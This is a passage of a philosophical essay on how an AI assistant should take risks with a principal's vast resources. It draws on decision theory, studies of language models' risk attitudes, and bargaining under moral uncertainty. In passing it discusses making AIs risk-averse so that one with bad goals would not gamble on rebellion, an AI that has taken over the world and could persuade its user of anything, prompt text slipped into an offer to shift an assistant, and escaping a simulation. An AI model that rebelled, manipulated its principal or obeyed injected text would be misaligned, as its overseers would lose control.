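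Copies of an assistant can also share a mistake. Suppose the gambles are independent, but the assistant's model of them is wrong and the real chance of winning is 4% instead of 10%. A million owners who accept would end up with about 800,000 shares between them, and adding more owners would make a loss more certain.

Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about rules for medical AI, combines several of these ideas. Zhou would defer to patients whose attitudes to risk are known. When they are unknown, Zhou would have policymakers maximise expected utility in frequent choices, avoid risk in rare choices that affect many people, and use any reasonable attitude in rare choices that affect few. Under these rules, a million assistants making a bet on physics at once would need to be cautious, while an assistant acting for one person whose attitude is unknown could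 use any reasonable attitude.

### People who exist only if the gamble pays

A principal who wants to fill the share with happy people is also choosing for those people. Buchak argues that because we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. If that is right, perhaps even a bold principal should refuse the running gamble for the sake of the people who might live in the share.

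Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that the idea fails when a choice determines who will exist. He first works out what respect requires when the same people exist either way. In an example from the working-paper version (Mogensen 2022), two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so the toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, and both would rather keep 5.

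But their total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11. Someone who applies the risk function to the total therefore sees no risk and tosses the coin, against the wishes of both people. To respect their attitudes, we have to value the gamble from each person's point of view before combining the results.

Pettigrew, whose argument about extinction applies a risk function to the total, has replied to Mogensen that we must justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, but not every decision that follows from it. Mogensen finds this implausible because people whose shared preference we had overridden would hardly be satisfied to hear that we had used their risk function to do it.

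Suppose a third person, Csaba, will exist only if the gamble succeeds. To value the gamble from his point of view, we need to know his welfare in the outcomes where he never exists. Mogensen thinks Csaba has no level of welfare in those outcomes, not even zero, just as logic has no temperature. Without that level, the formula for risk-weighted expected utility gives no result for Csaba.

Some philosophers assign zero to people who never exist. With r(p) = p², each possible inhabitant's 10% chance of a good life then gets a weight of 0.01. Twenty shares full of such people score 0.2, compared with 1 for a single share of people certain to exist, so the principal should refuse the gamble. Extending Buchak's caution to the share's inhabitants seems to require this view or something like it.

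Mogensen also considers a rule that avoids the missing number. It values each possible population using its own members' attitudes, as if that population were certain to exist, and then applies the risk function again to the results. He tests it on three equally likely cases:

| Case | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | Never exists | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | Never exists |

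The rule gives this gamble a score of 6.67. If we add Csaba to the third case with a welfare of 1, the score falls to 4.55, although nobody is worse off and one more person has a life worth living. The score falls because the second and third cases now contain the same three people, so the rule merges them into a single gamble. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0 in that gamble, and their caution reduces its value.

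The remaining option is to respect only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable, but it makes other people's attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reply to the argument about extinction in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), and they go further by disputing that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all.

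If Mogensen is right, respect for the future inhabitants of an empty share gives the assistant no reason to overrule a bold principal, because nearly all of them will exist in some outcomes and not in others. The principal still has to consider how good the outcomes would be, but that is a question about the value of lives, not about anyone's consent to risk.

But if 10²² people already live in the share and losing it would endanger them, they exist whatever the assistant chooses, so Mogensen's argument doesn't justify ignoring their attitudes to the risk. The same is true of people in neighbouring shares whom the gamble could harm. A principal might therefore be entitled to take the running gamble before anyone settles the share, but not afterwards.

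### Trustees

Trustees already take risks with other people's property. Most American states have adopted some form of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which requires a trustee to choose an overall level of risk that suits the trust's purposes and its beneficiaries' circumstances. In an example from the official commentary, a trust that builds up wealth for a rich young heir can bear more risk than one that supports an elderly widow of modest means. Courts judge a trustee's investment decisions by the whole portfolio instead of each investment alone, and by what the trustee knew at the time. Trustees must normally diversify. The person who sets up the trust can change any of these rules in its terms.

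This doesn't quite match any of Thoma's three views. The factors in the Act concern what the money is for and how much the beneficiaries depend on it. They don't include whether the beneficiaries are timid or bold by temperament.

A principal who owns a trillion star systems will have enough even after a loss, so the purpose of the share is a better guide than the principal's needs. If the share is only for the principal's own consumption, one star system is probably enough, and the gamble is harmless but pointless. If the share is meant to create as many happy lives as possible, the gamble could serve that purpose well. The duty to diversify would still count heavily against staking everything at once, so an assistant under similar rules should want explicit permission before accepting. It could take small favourable bets without asking, whereas an assistant that followed Buchak's default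 and considered each bet alone would refuse many of them.

### What people do when they choose for others

In experiments, people are only slightly more cautious with other people's outcomes than with their own. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* reproduces the abstract of Pavel Atanasov's review of 18 studies with 4,784 people. The average difference was 0.15 standard deviations. If choices follow a bell curve, about 56% of those made for others are more cautious than the average choice people make for themselves.

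The extra caution appeared mainly in studies where the other person could lose something (d = 0.33). There was no significant difference in studies with only gains at stake. Atanasov suggests that choosers try harder to avoid blame for losses than to earn credit for gains.

Even this small effect may not be general. Thoma cites a later review by Polman and Wu, in which people choosing for someone else were more cautious in some settings and bolder in others. Their choices also had little to do with what they thought that person would choose. So people don't seem to follow a rule of either deference or caution, although they may be wrong not to.

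If the pattern for losses does hold, the way an offer is described could matter a great deal. An owner who already has a share could lose it in the running gamble. Someone given the same offer before the stars are divided up, as a choice between one share for certain and a 10% chance of twenty, has only gains to consider. An assistant that imitated human choosers would be more cautious in the first case, even though the outcomes and odds are the same.

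## Learning a person's attitude, and what AI systems do now

Before an assistant can follow its principal's attitude to risk, it has to find out what that attitude is. The insurance the principal bought, the investments they chose and the bets they turned down are almost no evidence of their attitude to risks involving a trillion star systems, because the stakes of those choices were so much smaller.

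### What everyday choices leave out

A bounded curve is nearly straight over small stakes, so an assistant can't learn where it flattens from low-stakes choices. Those choices would be nearly the same for a cautious principal, whose saturation scale is one star system, and a bold one, whose saturation scale is 1,000 shares.

On the rough figure used for Jones's model, one star system would pay for $400 trillion of consumption a year. Even if the cautious principal's saturation scale were only one year of that consumption, they would pay just a thousandth of a cent to avoid a coin toss for $100,000. The bold principal would pay far less. Both amounts are too small for anyone to tell the two principals apart by watching how they handle money on Earth.

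Some people turn down small bets in their favour. Rabin's theorem shows why an assistant would be wrong to infer from this that their value curve bends sharply.

### Rabin's theorem

A person whose utility curve makes them refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, whatever the prize.

Let r be the utility of the last $100 the person owns. Dividing gains into blocks of $110 gives an upper limit on the value of any prize.

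1. The person refuses the bet, so the next $110 is worth at most r to them.
2. If they were $110 richer, they would refuse again. The second $110 is therefore worth at most as much as the last $100 they would then own.
3. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110 block. Because the curve bends down, it is worth at most 10/11 of the block, so the second block is worth at most (10/11)r.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later block. All the blocks together, however many there are, are worth at most

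r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Losses go the other way. Losing the last $100 costs r, and losing the next $100 costs at least as much, because the curve is steeper lower down. If the person had already lost $200, they would still refuse the bet, so a third loss of $100 would hurt at least as much as winning $110 would help. Those $110 are made up of the second $100 they lost and the steepest tenth of the first, which together are worth at least 1.1r. The cost of losing $100 therefore rises by at least a tenth with every $200 lost, and losing $1,000 costs at least

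2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

Since no prize is worth more than 11r, the person refuses.

By the same arithmetic, a principal who would always refuse a coin toss between losing 100 star systems and winning 110 would also have to refuse a coin toss between losing 1,000, a billionth of one share, and winning every star within reach.

The results are absurd even if the refusals stop above some level of wealth. The post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* describes Neville, who refuses a coin toss between losing $50 and winning $55 unless he has at least $20,000. If Neville has $15,000, he must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,500 and winning $150,000.

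Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than the curve must explain most refusals of small bets. Commenters on the post suggested that a stranger who offers you a favourable bet may know something about the coin, and that a bet for 50 cents isn't worth thinking about. They also suggested that people tend to judge a bet by what they could gain or lose, not by the total wealth they would end up with. One commenter doubted that Neville would still refuse if somebody described the bet as an even chance of ending with $14,950 or $15,055.

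None of these explanations is relevant to how much a second share is worth. In Buchak's theory, by contrast, the same risk function can explain why a principal refuses both the small bet and the running gamble. So the assistant has to find out why the principal refused the small bet before it can learn anything from the refusal.

### Asking directly

The assistant could ask the principal how willing they are to take risks, which may work better than offering bets. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked 254 people to describe two risky decisions from their own lives, such as whether to start a new career, and to choose between a bold and a cautious piece of AI advice on each. They also had these people fill in a survey about activities such as skydiving and disagreeing with an authority figure, and choose between lotteries with real prizes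 of up to $10. The survey scores predicted which kind of advice people preferred, but the lottery choices did not.

In a second experiment, 293 people wrote advice for somebody else. Neither their survey scores nor their lottery choices predicted how risky that advice was. So a survey may help an assistant learn what a person wants for themselves, but it is a poor guide to how they would choose for the inhabitants of their share.

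A survey also measures temperament, which doesn't determine whether twenty shares score more than 10. Someone who would happily skydive might think one share is all anyone needs, while a shy person who never gambles might value every happy life equally and want the assistant to accept the gamble.

### Thought experiments at several scales

The assistant could ask the principal about the same gamble at several scales. Suppose the principal can either keep the star systems they own or gamble them. A win would leave them with twenty times as many, and a loss with a tenth. The table gives the lowest chance of winning that they should accept on each of four curves, if they give risk itself no extra weight. The last column is for the principal who spends the first million star systems on themselves and the rest on moral aims.

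| Star systems owned | Linear | Logarithmic | Exponential, saturation scale one share | Logarithmic to a million, then linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 4.5% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| A million | 4.5% | 43% | 4.5% | 11% |
| A trillion | 4.5% | 43% | 59% | 4.5% |

At a thousand star systems, the linear principal and the exponential principal give the same answer. At a trillion, one accepts a 4.5% chance and the other requires 59%. In the other columns, the two principals who agree at the smallest scale also give very different answers as the scale grows. The assistant needs the principal's answer to the question about a trillion star systems, which is the one the principal is least able to picture.

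People who ignore the numbers would give the same answer in every row, so they would seem to have linear or logarithmic value. The experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000 suggests this could happen. An assistant could guard against it by describing what would happen in each outcome, such as how many people would live and for how long. It could also describe the same gamble twice, once as gains and losses and once as final totals. If the answers differ, the principal doesn't yet have a settled attitude for the assistant to follow.

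### Predicting what the person would conclude

When the person has no settled attitude to risk, the assistant could try to predict what they would think after years of reflection. Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the difficulties online.

Kokotajlo imagined an AI that has taken over the world on your behalf and is waiting for orders. You suspect it could convince you of any of several answers to many philosophical questions, even if it told you only things it believed. It has also shown poor judgement: when you asked about ethics, it said that only minimising suffering matters, but it turned out that by suffering it basically meant training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. You have stopped asking for its reasons because you are afraid it will persuade you.

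The running gamble could easily be one of those questions, and the assistant could influence the answer without lying. If it began with common-sense utopia and went on to the St Petersburg game, the principal might decide that value has an upper limit and refuse. The same principal might accept if the assistant began with Harsanyi's proof and went on to the machine that could save ten times as many lives.

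Kokotajlo mentioned the usual remedy, which he credited to Yudkowsky, Christiano and others. You ask the AI to predict what you would conclude if you were a bit smarter and had more time, and to explain how the result depends on where you start. Dai didn't trust himself as a starting point because he thought he might be too biased. He also thought that many people, and even whole societies, might turn out badly if an AI extrapolated their views.

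He suggested simulating a wide range of civilisations and studying the conclusions they reach. To protect himself from persuasion, he would lock the results in a secure database and have simple algorithms gather statistics before he read any arguments. He would want to know what proportion of civilisations believe they have solved ethics or decision theory, how many different solutions they have found, and whether certain kinds of civilisation favour certain solutions. He argued that thousands or even millions of simulations would use very few resources compared with wasting a universe's resources on a philosophical mistake.

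Kokotajlo asked why someone who trusted the AI to pick out good reasoning from the simulations wouldn't trust it to do the reasoning itself. He suggested that the person could tell it to do ten thousand years of philosophy using only kinds of argument they accept. Dai answered that he would start with the statistics, which he didn't think he could get by asking an AI to do philosophy.

Statistics about what other civilisations decided seem safer than arguments from a very persuasive AI, but they can't settle much by themselves. If 70% of civilisations decided that value has no upper limit, the other 30% could still be right. If the goal is to learn this principal's attitude rather than the moral truth, other civilisations' views are mostly irrelevant.

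A smaller version of the idea would suit the assistant better. It could predict the principal's conclusion a thousand times, with the arguments in a different order each time. If the principal refuses the running gamble in nearly all the predictions, the assistant has a good reason to refuse it. If the predictions split evenly, reflection doesn't settle the matter, and the assistant needs a default such as Buchak's. But if the assistant has poor philosophical judgement, all its predictions could contain the same mistake.

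### Copying the user or offering a range

An assistant that understands a person's attitude to risk well need not act on it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes the tool's attitude, and users choose the tool that suits them from a range.

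They model the second design on a broker's menu of investments. In one such menu, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. The broker offers no all-stock or all-bond portfolio, so customers can choose only among attitudes to risk that experts consider reasonable.

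Clatterbuck and colleagues also list intermediate designs. For instance, an assistant could copy its user's attitude except where it is unreasonable, or start from a default that the user's behaviour can only partly shift.

They think a proxy suits people for whom caution is a goal, while a tool suits people for whom it is only a method. Users can predict what a proxy will do if they know themselves well, and what a tool will do by looking at its record. Neither method helps much with the running gamble, because the principal has never faced a choice like it and no tool has a record of managing star systems.

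A menu still has one advantage for a principal who can't put numbers on their values. The assistant could describe what each setting would do. For example, one setting would accept the running gamble and leave them with a single star system nine times out of ten. Many people would find it easier to choose between those descriptions than to say how much twenty shares are worth.

To calibrate a proxy, a developer could train it to imitate choices it has seen the user make, have the user describe their attitude in a prompt, or fit a model to the user's choices between options. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare these approaches and the data each requires. They find that hypothetical choices between lotteries don't predict what people actually do, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results. As a starting point, they suggest a fixed scheme that sorts users into broad classes without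 learning.

Nobody has ever made an actual choice about a trillion star systems, so anyone calibrating an assistant to gambles on that scale has only hypothetical choices to work from, and these are the least reliable kind of evidence according to the report.

The assistant might instead guess the principal's attitude from what similar people choose. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested how well two ChatGPT models could reproduce the lottery choices in four sets of survey data. The models did poorly, and they were less accurate when prompted in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' linguistic context. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

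### What present models do

An assistant that nobody has calibrated acts on whatever attitude to risk its training produced. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks, each run 100 times per model. In one task, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. The investment gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral investor would put in all $10. Some models always did, while others invested little or nothing. Each model was fairly consistent across tasks and stakes, but models from the same family could differ sharply. An update might therefore make a principal's assistant bolder or more timid without anyone intending it.

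Ouyang, Yun and Zheng also gave five models extra training to be harmless, helpful and honest. When this training raised a model's ethics score by 10%, its appetite for risk fell by 2% to 8%. An earlier version of the work, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), reports a larger change in a small model called Mistral 7B, which usually gave risk-neutral answers before the extra training and gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time after training on all three qualities. In both versions, the models stayed cautious even when prompts told them to love risk.

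Other researchers have found models' attitudes to risk easier to change. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues gave ten models a standard series of ten choices between a safer option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each option's higher payment rose from 10% to 100% over the series, and a risk-neutral person picks the safer option in the first four choices. They told each model to be a "highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual" in one condition and an adventure-seeker in another, and repeated each condition 35 times.

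Most of the models changed their choices a great deal, but a small Llama model hardly reacted, and DeepSeek-chat took more risks when told to be cautious. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), cautious prompts lowered risk-taking scores from the mid-to-high 20s to the low 20s, and aggressive prompts raised them to between 30 and 45. Researchers can also change a model's attitude to risk by adjusting its internal activity directly. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), the change carried over to tasks quite unlike the ones used to find the adjustment.

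These results may not conflict with the persistent caution that Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found, since the models that showed it had just had extra training that made them cautious. If an assistant's attitude changes easily, its principal could set it with a sentence, but so could another owner who slipped a sentence into the terms of an offer. An instruction such as "be cautious" also doesn't specify a saturation scale.

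In the largest recent test, Fish and colleagues gave 54 models the survey and the dilemmas they had used with people, along with lotteries that included a 1% chance of a billion dollars. Only 29 models answered capably and consistently enough to include in the main analysis. Those 29 were, on the whole, slightly more risk-averse than people, and they differed less from one another than people do.

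When the prize was $10, the models often treated a lottery as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher average payout. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more, so small bets are a poor guide to a model's attitude to risk too.

One question offered $30,000 for certain or a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble. Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment, partly because nobody could repeat the gamble often enough to get the average. Yet Claude Opus 5 was quite adventurous in the survey, rating its willingness to go whitewater rafting in high water five out of seven. Across the 29 models, a model's survey scores predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices didn't.

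If these models gave the same kinds of reason for the running gamble, Grok would probably accept it and Claude would probably refuse. Nobody can repeat the gamble after losing, so Claude's reason would apply to every principal, but a linear principal would disagree with it.

Some models keep a similar attitude to risk in very different settings. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone in wind, sort hospital patients by urgency, and invest money. Before acting, each participant rated how dangerous the situation was, so the researchers could distinguish participants who misjudged the danger from those who saw it and accepted it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious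 in the other two.

The six models also differed less from one another than the human participants did. If billions of owners relied on a few uncalibrated models, the assistants would probably manage the shares with a narrower range of attitudes than the owners have.

### The assistant's attitude to its own resources

A trustee who is cautious with their own savings can still take risks with a client's if the client wants that. An AI assistant could likewise keep its own attitude to risk separate from the person's, but present models may not do so reliably.

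Fish and colleagues looked at 44,196 pieces of advice that the 29 models gave to the people in their first experiment. For each extra point in a model's own survey score, on a seven-point scale, the chance that it recommended the riskier option rose by about five percentage points. The estimate for the user's own score was three percentage points, but it was uncertain enough to fit either no effect or one as large as the models' own. The models saw only the user's description of the dilemma, not their survey answers. The result is therefore consistent with an assistant that falls back on its own attitude when it doesn't know the user's, but it doesn't show what the assistant would do if it knew the user's attitude.

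Developers may also want an assistant's attitude to risk with its own resources to differ from its principal's. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AIs cautious so that one with bad goals would accept a modest wage instead of gambling on a rebellion. Such an AI could still manage a client's wealth risk-neutrally if its pay gave it the right incentives. Similarly, most traders are risk-averse about their own money, so hedge funds design salaries and bonuses that encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

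A lottery is one way to do this. Suppose the AI gets either a fixed bonus or nothing, with a 5% chance of the bonus for each share the principal ends up with. If the AI refuses the running gamble, its chance of the bonus is 5%. If it accepts, its chance is 10%, because winning the gamble makes the bonus certain. Since there is only one possible bonus, even the most cautious AI prefers the higher chance, so it accepts, as a principal with linear value would want.

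The principal can use the same method to produce other attitudes. If their value function is exponential with a saturation scale of one share, they can set the chance of the bonus at 63% for one share and almost 100% for twenty. The AI has a 63% chance of the bonus if it keeps the share and about a 10% chance if it gambles, so it refuses the gamble. The method can't reproduce a risk function such as r(p) = p², because the AI's overall chance of the bonus is always an average across the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A principal with that attitude would have to reward the choice rather than its result.

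Mistakes in the payment scheme could lead to large losses. If the AI earned its bonus only for gains above one share, it would get nothing for keeping the share and would gamble it on even a one-in-a-million chance of twenty shares. Someone also has to know the principal's attitude to risk before they can write the right scheme.

Paying an AI by results also involves long delays when the results are in other galaxies. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests deferring payment for work that is hard to judge, and in its examples the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. At that rate, a payment due in a thousand years would have to be more than 10⁴¹ times as large as one made today to be worth as much to the AI. A principal who staked the share on a distant settlement would need a much more patient AI, or would have to judge its work long before the outcome was known.

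Another worry is that training an AI to be cautious with its own resources could make it timid in general. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that such training might produce an unambitious or easily satisfied character, and calls for experiments. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have since run some in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote short descriptions of an AI that is risk-averse about "the resources under my control", and trained four open models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. The target attitude to risk was an exponential curve with a saturation scale of $100.

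In the two Gemma models, where the training worked best, the new attitude carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to saving lives and to another user's money. The training therefore only partly confined the caution to the AI's own resources. As a side effect, all four models came to prefer more immediate rewards, which a long-lived principal wouldn't welcome.

Even a small leak could matter a great deal for a share. An assistant that applied a saturation scale of $100 to its principal's resources would value one star system and a trillion almost equally. It would refuse the running gamble, but would also have almost no reason to prevent a loss that left the principal with a single star system.

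## Trades and hedges between people and views that differ on returns

An assistant that knows its principal's attitude to risk can look for other owners whose attitude is different. Suppose someone offers the running gamble to a principal with logarithmic value, who values it at 21 star systems. A neighbour with linear value, who owns several shares, values it at two shares. The principal's assistant should accept the gamble and sell the outcome in advance for, say, 1.5 shares. The principal then has 1.5 shares for certain, and the neighbour gains half a share on average. So a cautious principal has reason to refuse the running gamble only if no bolder owner will give more than one share for it.

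### Who should carry the risk

Economists call a division of resources efficient if no other division would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026), in *Betting under Common Beliefs*, use the standard condition for dividing a risk efficiently, which economists call the Borch rule. For two owners with utility functions u and v, there must be a fixed number λ such that

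u′(x) = λ × v′(y)

in every possible outcome. Here x and y are what the two own in that outcome, and u′ and v′ are the extra utility each would get from a little more.

If the second owner values resources linearly, v′ is the same in every outcome, so u′ must be too. If the first owner has diminishing returns, u′ is constant only when x is constant. The linear owner therefore takes all the risk, as long as they own enough to cover the losses.

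This kind of trade requires a risk that nobody can avoid. If the total is certain and everyone agrees about the odds, owners with diminishing returns have nothing to gain by betting with each other. Beißner and colleagues found an exception for people who weight probabilities unevenly, as in Buchak's theory. An owner who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² still has no reason to bet. But an owner who gives a small chance of a large win more weight than its probability may do best to buy a gamble from the others. Beißner and colleagues treat that weighting as a mistake and consider paying for education to correct it. If a principal held the attitude on reflection, their assistant might arrange the bet instead.

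Forethought gives an example of a risk that could remain even with very advanced technology: nobody may be able to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. The number of stars within reach could also remain uncertain.

### A trade over the size of the universe

Suppose the universe is equally likely to hold 10²² or 10³⁰ star systems. One owner values systems linearly. The other's value is bounded and follows an exponential curve with a saturation scale of 10²² systems. Each starts with half of the systems. Before anyone learns the universe's size, they agree that the bounded owner will get everything in the small universe and 10²⁴ systems in the large one.

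| | Bounded owner: small universe | Bounded owner: large universe | Bounded owner's expected utility | Linear owner's expected holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.70 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Trade | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 0.82 | 5 × 10²⁹ |

In the small universe, the trade raises the bounded owner's utility from 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39, to 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. In the large universe, their utility is practically 1 with or without the trade, because even 10²⁴ systems are a hundred times the saturation scale. The linear owner gives up everything in the small universe but almost doubles their holdings in the large one. What they give up is only a hundred-millionth of what they would have owned in the large universe without the trade.

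The two could negotiate how many systems the bounded owner gets in the large universe. The bounded owner would accept as few as 1.4 × 10²², and the linear owner would still gain if they left the bounded owner almost half of that universe. But 10²⁴ systems are only a millionth of the large universe, so the linear owner has little reason to push for less.

Most principals would own far less than half the universe. The same trade works between two neighbours with one share each if the bounded owner's saturation scale is two shares. But an owner of one share whose saturation scale was 10²² systems would value resources almost linearly in either universe, and so would have little reason to trade. The example also assumes that each owner values only the resources they control, not happy lives wherever those lives exist.

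After the trade, the linear owner controls 99.9999% of the large universe. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people for whom the value of extra resources levels off may trade away most of their resources in this way, because they prefer safe resources near Earth to distant ones that somebody else may already occupy. The largest possible futures would then, with everyone's consent, mostly reflect the values of people with linear preferences.

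Even owners whose utility curves bend upward can find trading partners. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who will either both receive 10 gold pieces or both receive 40, with equal probability. Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold, and Vespasian's is the square of his. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 10 pieces if they receive 10 each, and Amicus will give Vespasian 10 if they receive 40 each. Each still expects 25 pieces, but Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.7 to 5.0 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,250.

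### Deals that nobody made

In 2014, Wei Dai asked what should happen if the universe turns out to be small and nobody has signed anything. His example has two characters. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist who discounts it heavily. Some years ago, they thought there was an even chance that the universe could support at least 3^^^3 computer operations, and an even chance that it could support only 10¹²⁰. (3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the power of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high.)

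They could have agreed that Tom would give Eve his whole $1 million fortune if the universe was small, and that Eve would give Tom $100,000 if it was large. Tom would have been happy with these terms, because a little more influence over the large universe is worth more to him than everything he could do in the small one.

The best guess is now that our universe is the small one. Most people are unsure whether Tom or Eve is right. Dai wondered whether, if the two sides of such a person would have made the deal, Tom's side should now yield as though it had. An undecided principal would then stop caring how much of space goes to waste. The reasoning resembles updateless decision theory, under which people should follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned the facts.

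Dai noticed that he still cared about the waste, and he didn't endorse the conclusion. He found it counterintuitive, thought the theory might be wrong, and pointed out that nobody knows how to apply its mathematics to humans.

One reader objected that a deal binds nobody if one side could not have kept it. If the universe had turned out to be large, Dai might have been unable to work harder for the distant future, because big sacrifices make people less productive for years. The reader also thought the imaginary deal was unnecessary. A philanthropist who divides their money between present and future causes, and then learns that the universe is small, should move some of it to present causes even without a deal, because the future ones now look less valuable.

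That second point doesn't apply to someone who is sure that value is linear, since they have no other cause to move the money to. But between two people, the lack of a real agreement seems decisive. Eve has no claim on money that Tom never promised her, and Tom had no assurance that she would have paid him. The argument has more force within one person, who might want the two sides of their character to treat each other fairly. It is also a good reason to make real agreements now, while the size of the universe is still uncertain.

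Dai's sequel, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), gives Tom's side another hope. Our universe might be a simulation running in a much larger one. A superintelligence descended from us could spend some of our resources looking for such universes and for ways to influence them or get out of the simulation. It might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology, or appeal to their altruism. The simulators might also let us out because they wanted someone to talk to.

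Dai was unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He thought the resemblance was not very close, and he recommended only that we get into a position to work out the right answer. Because experiments can't correct mistakes about such questions, he wanted AI systems whose philosophical skill keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users instead of merely deferring to them.

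If Dai is right, the linear owner shouldn't trade away all of the small universe, because they would want some resources left for the search. If they kept 10¹² systems, or one share, the bounded owner's utility would fall by less than a ten-billionth of a point.

### One principal who is unsure

Suppose a principal gives 60% credence to exponential value with a saturation scale of one share, and 40% to linear value. On both views the share is for happy lives, and the views differ only in how value grows. The best-known method for such cases, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option on each view and averages the scores, weighted by credence.

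The two views have no common unit, so the assistant has to choose some amount of resources that is worth the same on both, and its choice can reverse the answer. The last column gives the best stake if the principal can gamble only part of their resources.

| Amount worth the same on both views | Score for keeping the share | Score for the running gamble | Choice | Best fraction to stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
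| The first star system | 0.78 | 0.86 | Accept | 70% |
| One share | 1 | 0.89 | Refuse | 25% |
| Twenty shares | 0.40 | 0.10 | Refuse | 4% |

The first row requires the same comparison as the earlier case in which a 1% credence in linear value led an assistant to hand over the share to a stranger. Philosophers have proposed general rules for such comparisons, such as giving every view the same range or variance of scores, but under these rules the result depends on which options the assistant includes.

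The philosopher Nicholas Makins would ask how much the person would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers can share a scale because they are all one person's desires. This suits an assistant that serves a person. But a principal who can't imagine the difference between one share and twenty may report almost equal desires for both, and the view that value rises linearly with resources would then have hardly any influence.

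### Bargaining between views

Other methods avoid the comparison. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. In an imaginary parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

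If the gamble in the running example is all or nothing, this principal's delegates cannot compromise, and they reject it by 60 votes to 40. If they can stake part of the share, the delegates for bounded value prefer to stake about 4%, and those for linear value prefer to stake everything. Both sides would do better with any stake between roughly 43% and 55% than with a lottery that gives a 60% chance of staking about 4% and a 40% chance of staking everything.

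Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. With these credences, the principal should choose the option that maximises

(B − b)^0.6 × (L − l)^0.4,

where B and L are the option's expected values on the bounded and linear views, and b and l are the values of a fallback if the two sides can't agree. Changing either view's unit doesn't affect the choice. If the fallback gives each view the value of its own worst stake, the principal should stake 47% of the share. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely correct fallback, so the method replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

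Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, choose the fallback by treating each view as the owner of a part of the resources proportional to the person's credence in it. The representative of linear value stakes 40% of the share, and the representative of bounded value keeps the rest. The person ends with 0.6 shares nine times out of ten and 8.6 shares otherwise.

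Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory that values deworming pills for distant children five times as highly as local soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that values them the other way round. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60:40, which many people would find more natural.

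A simple split can also waste resources. If Jane were torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong, she might give half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two gifts would cancel out. Buying malaria nets is better than doing nothing on both theories, so the representatives would agree to buy nets.

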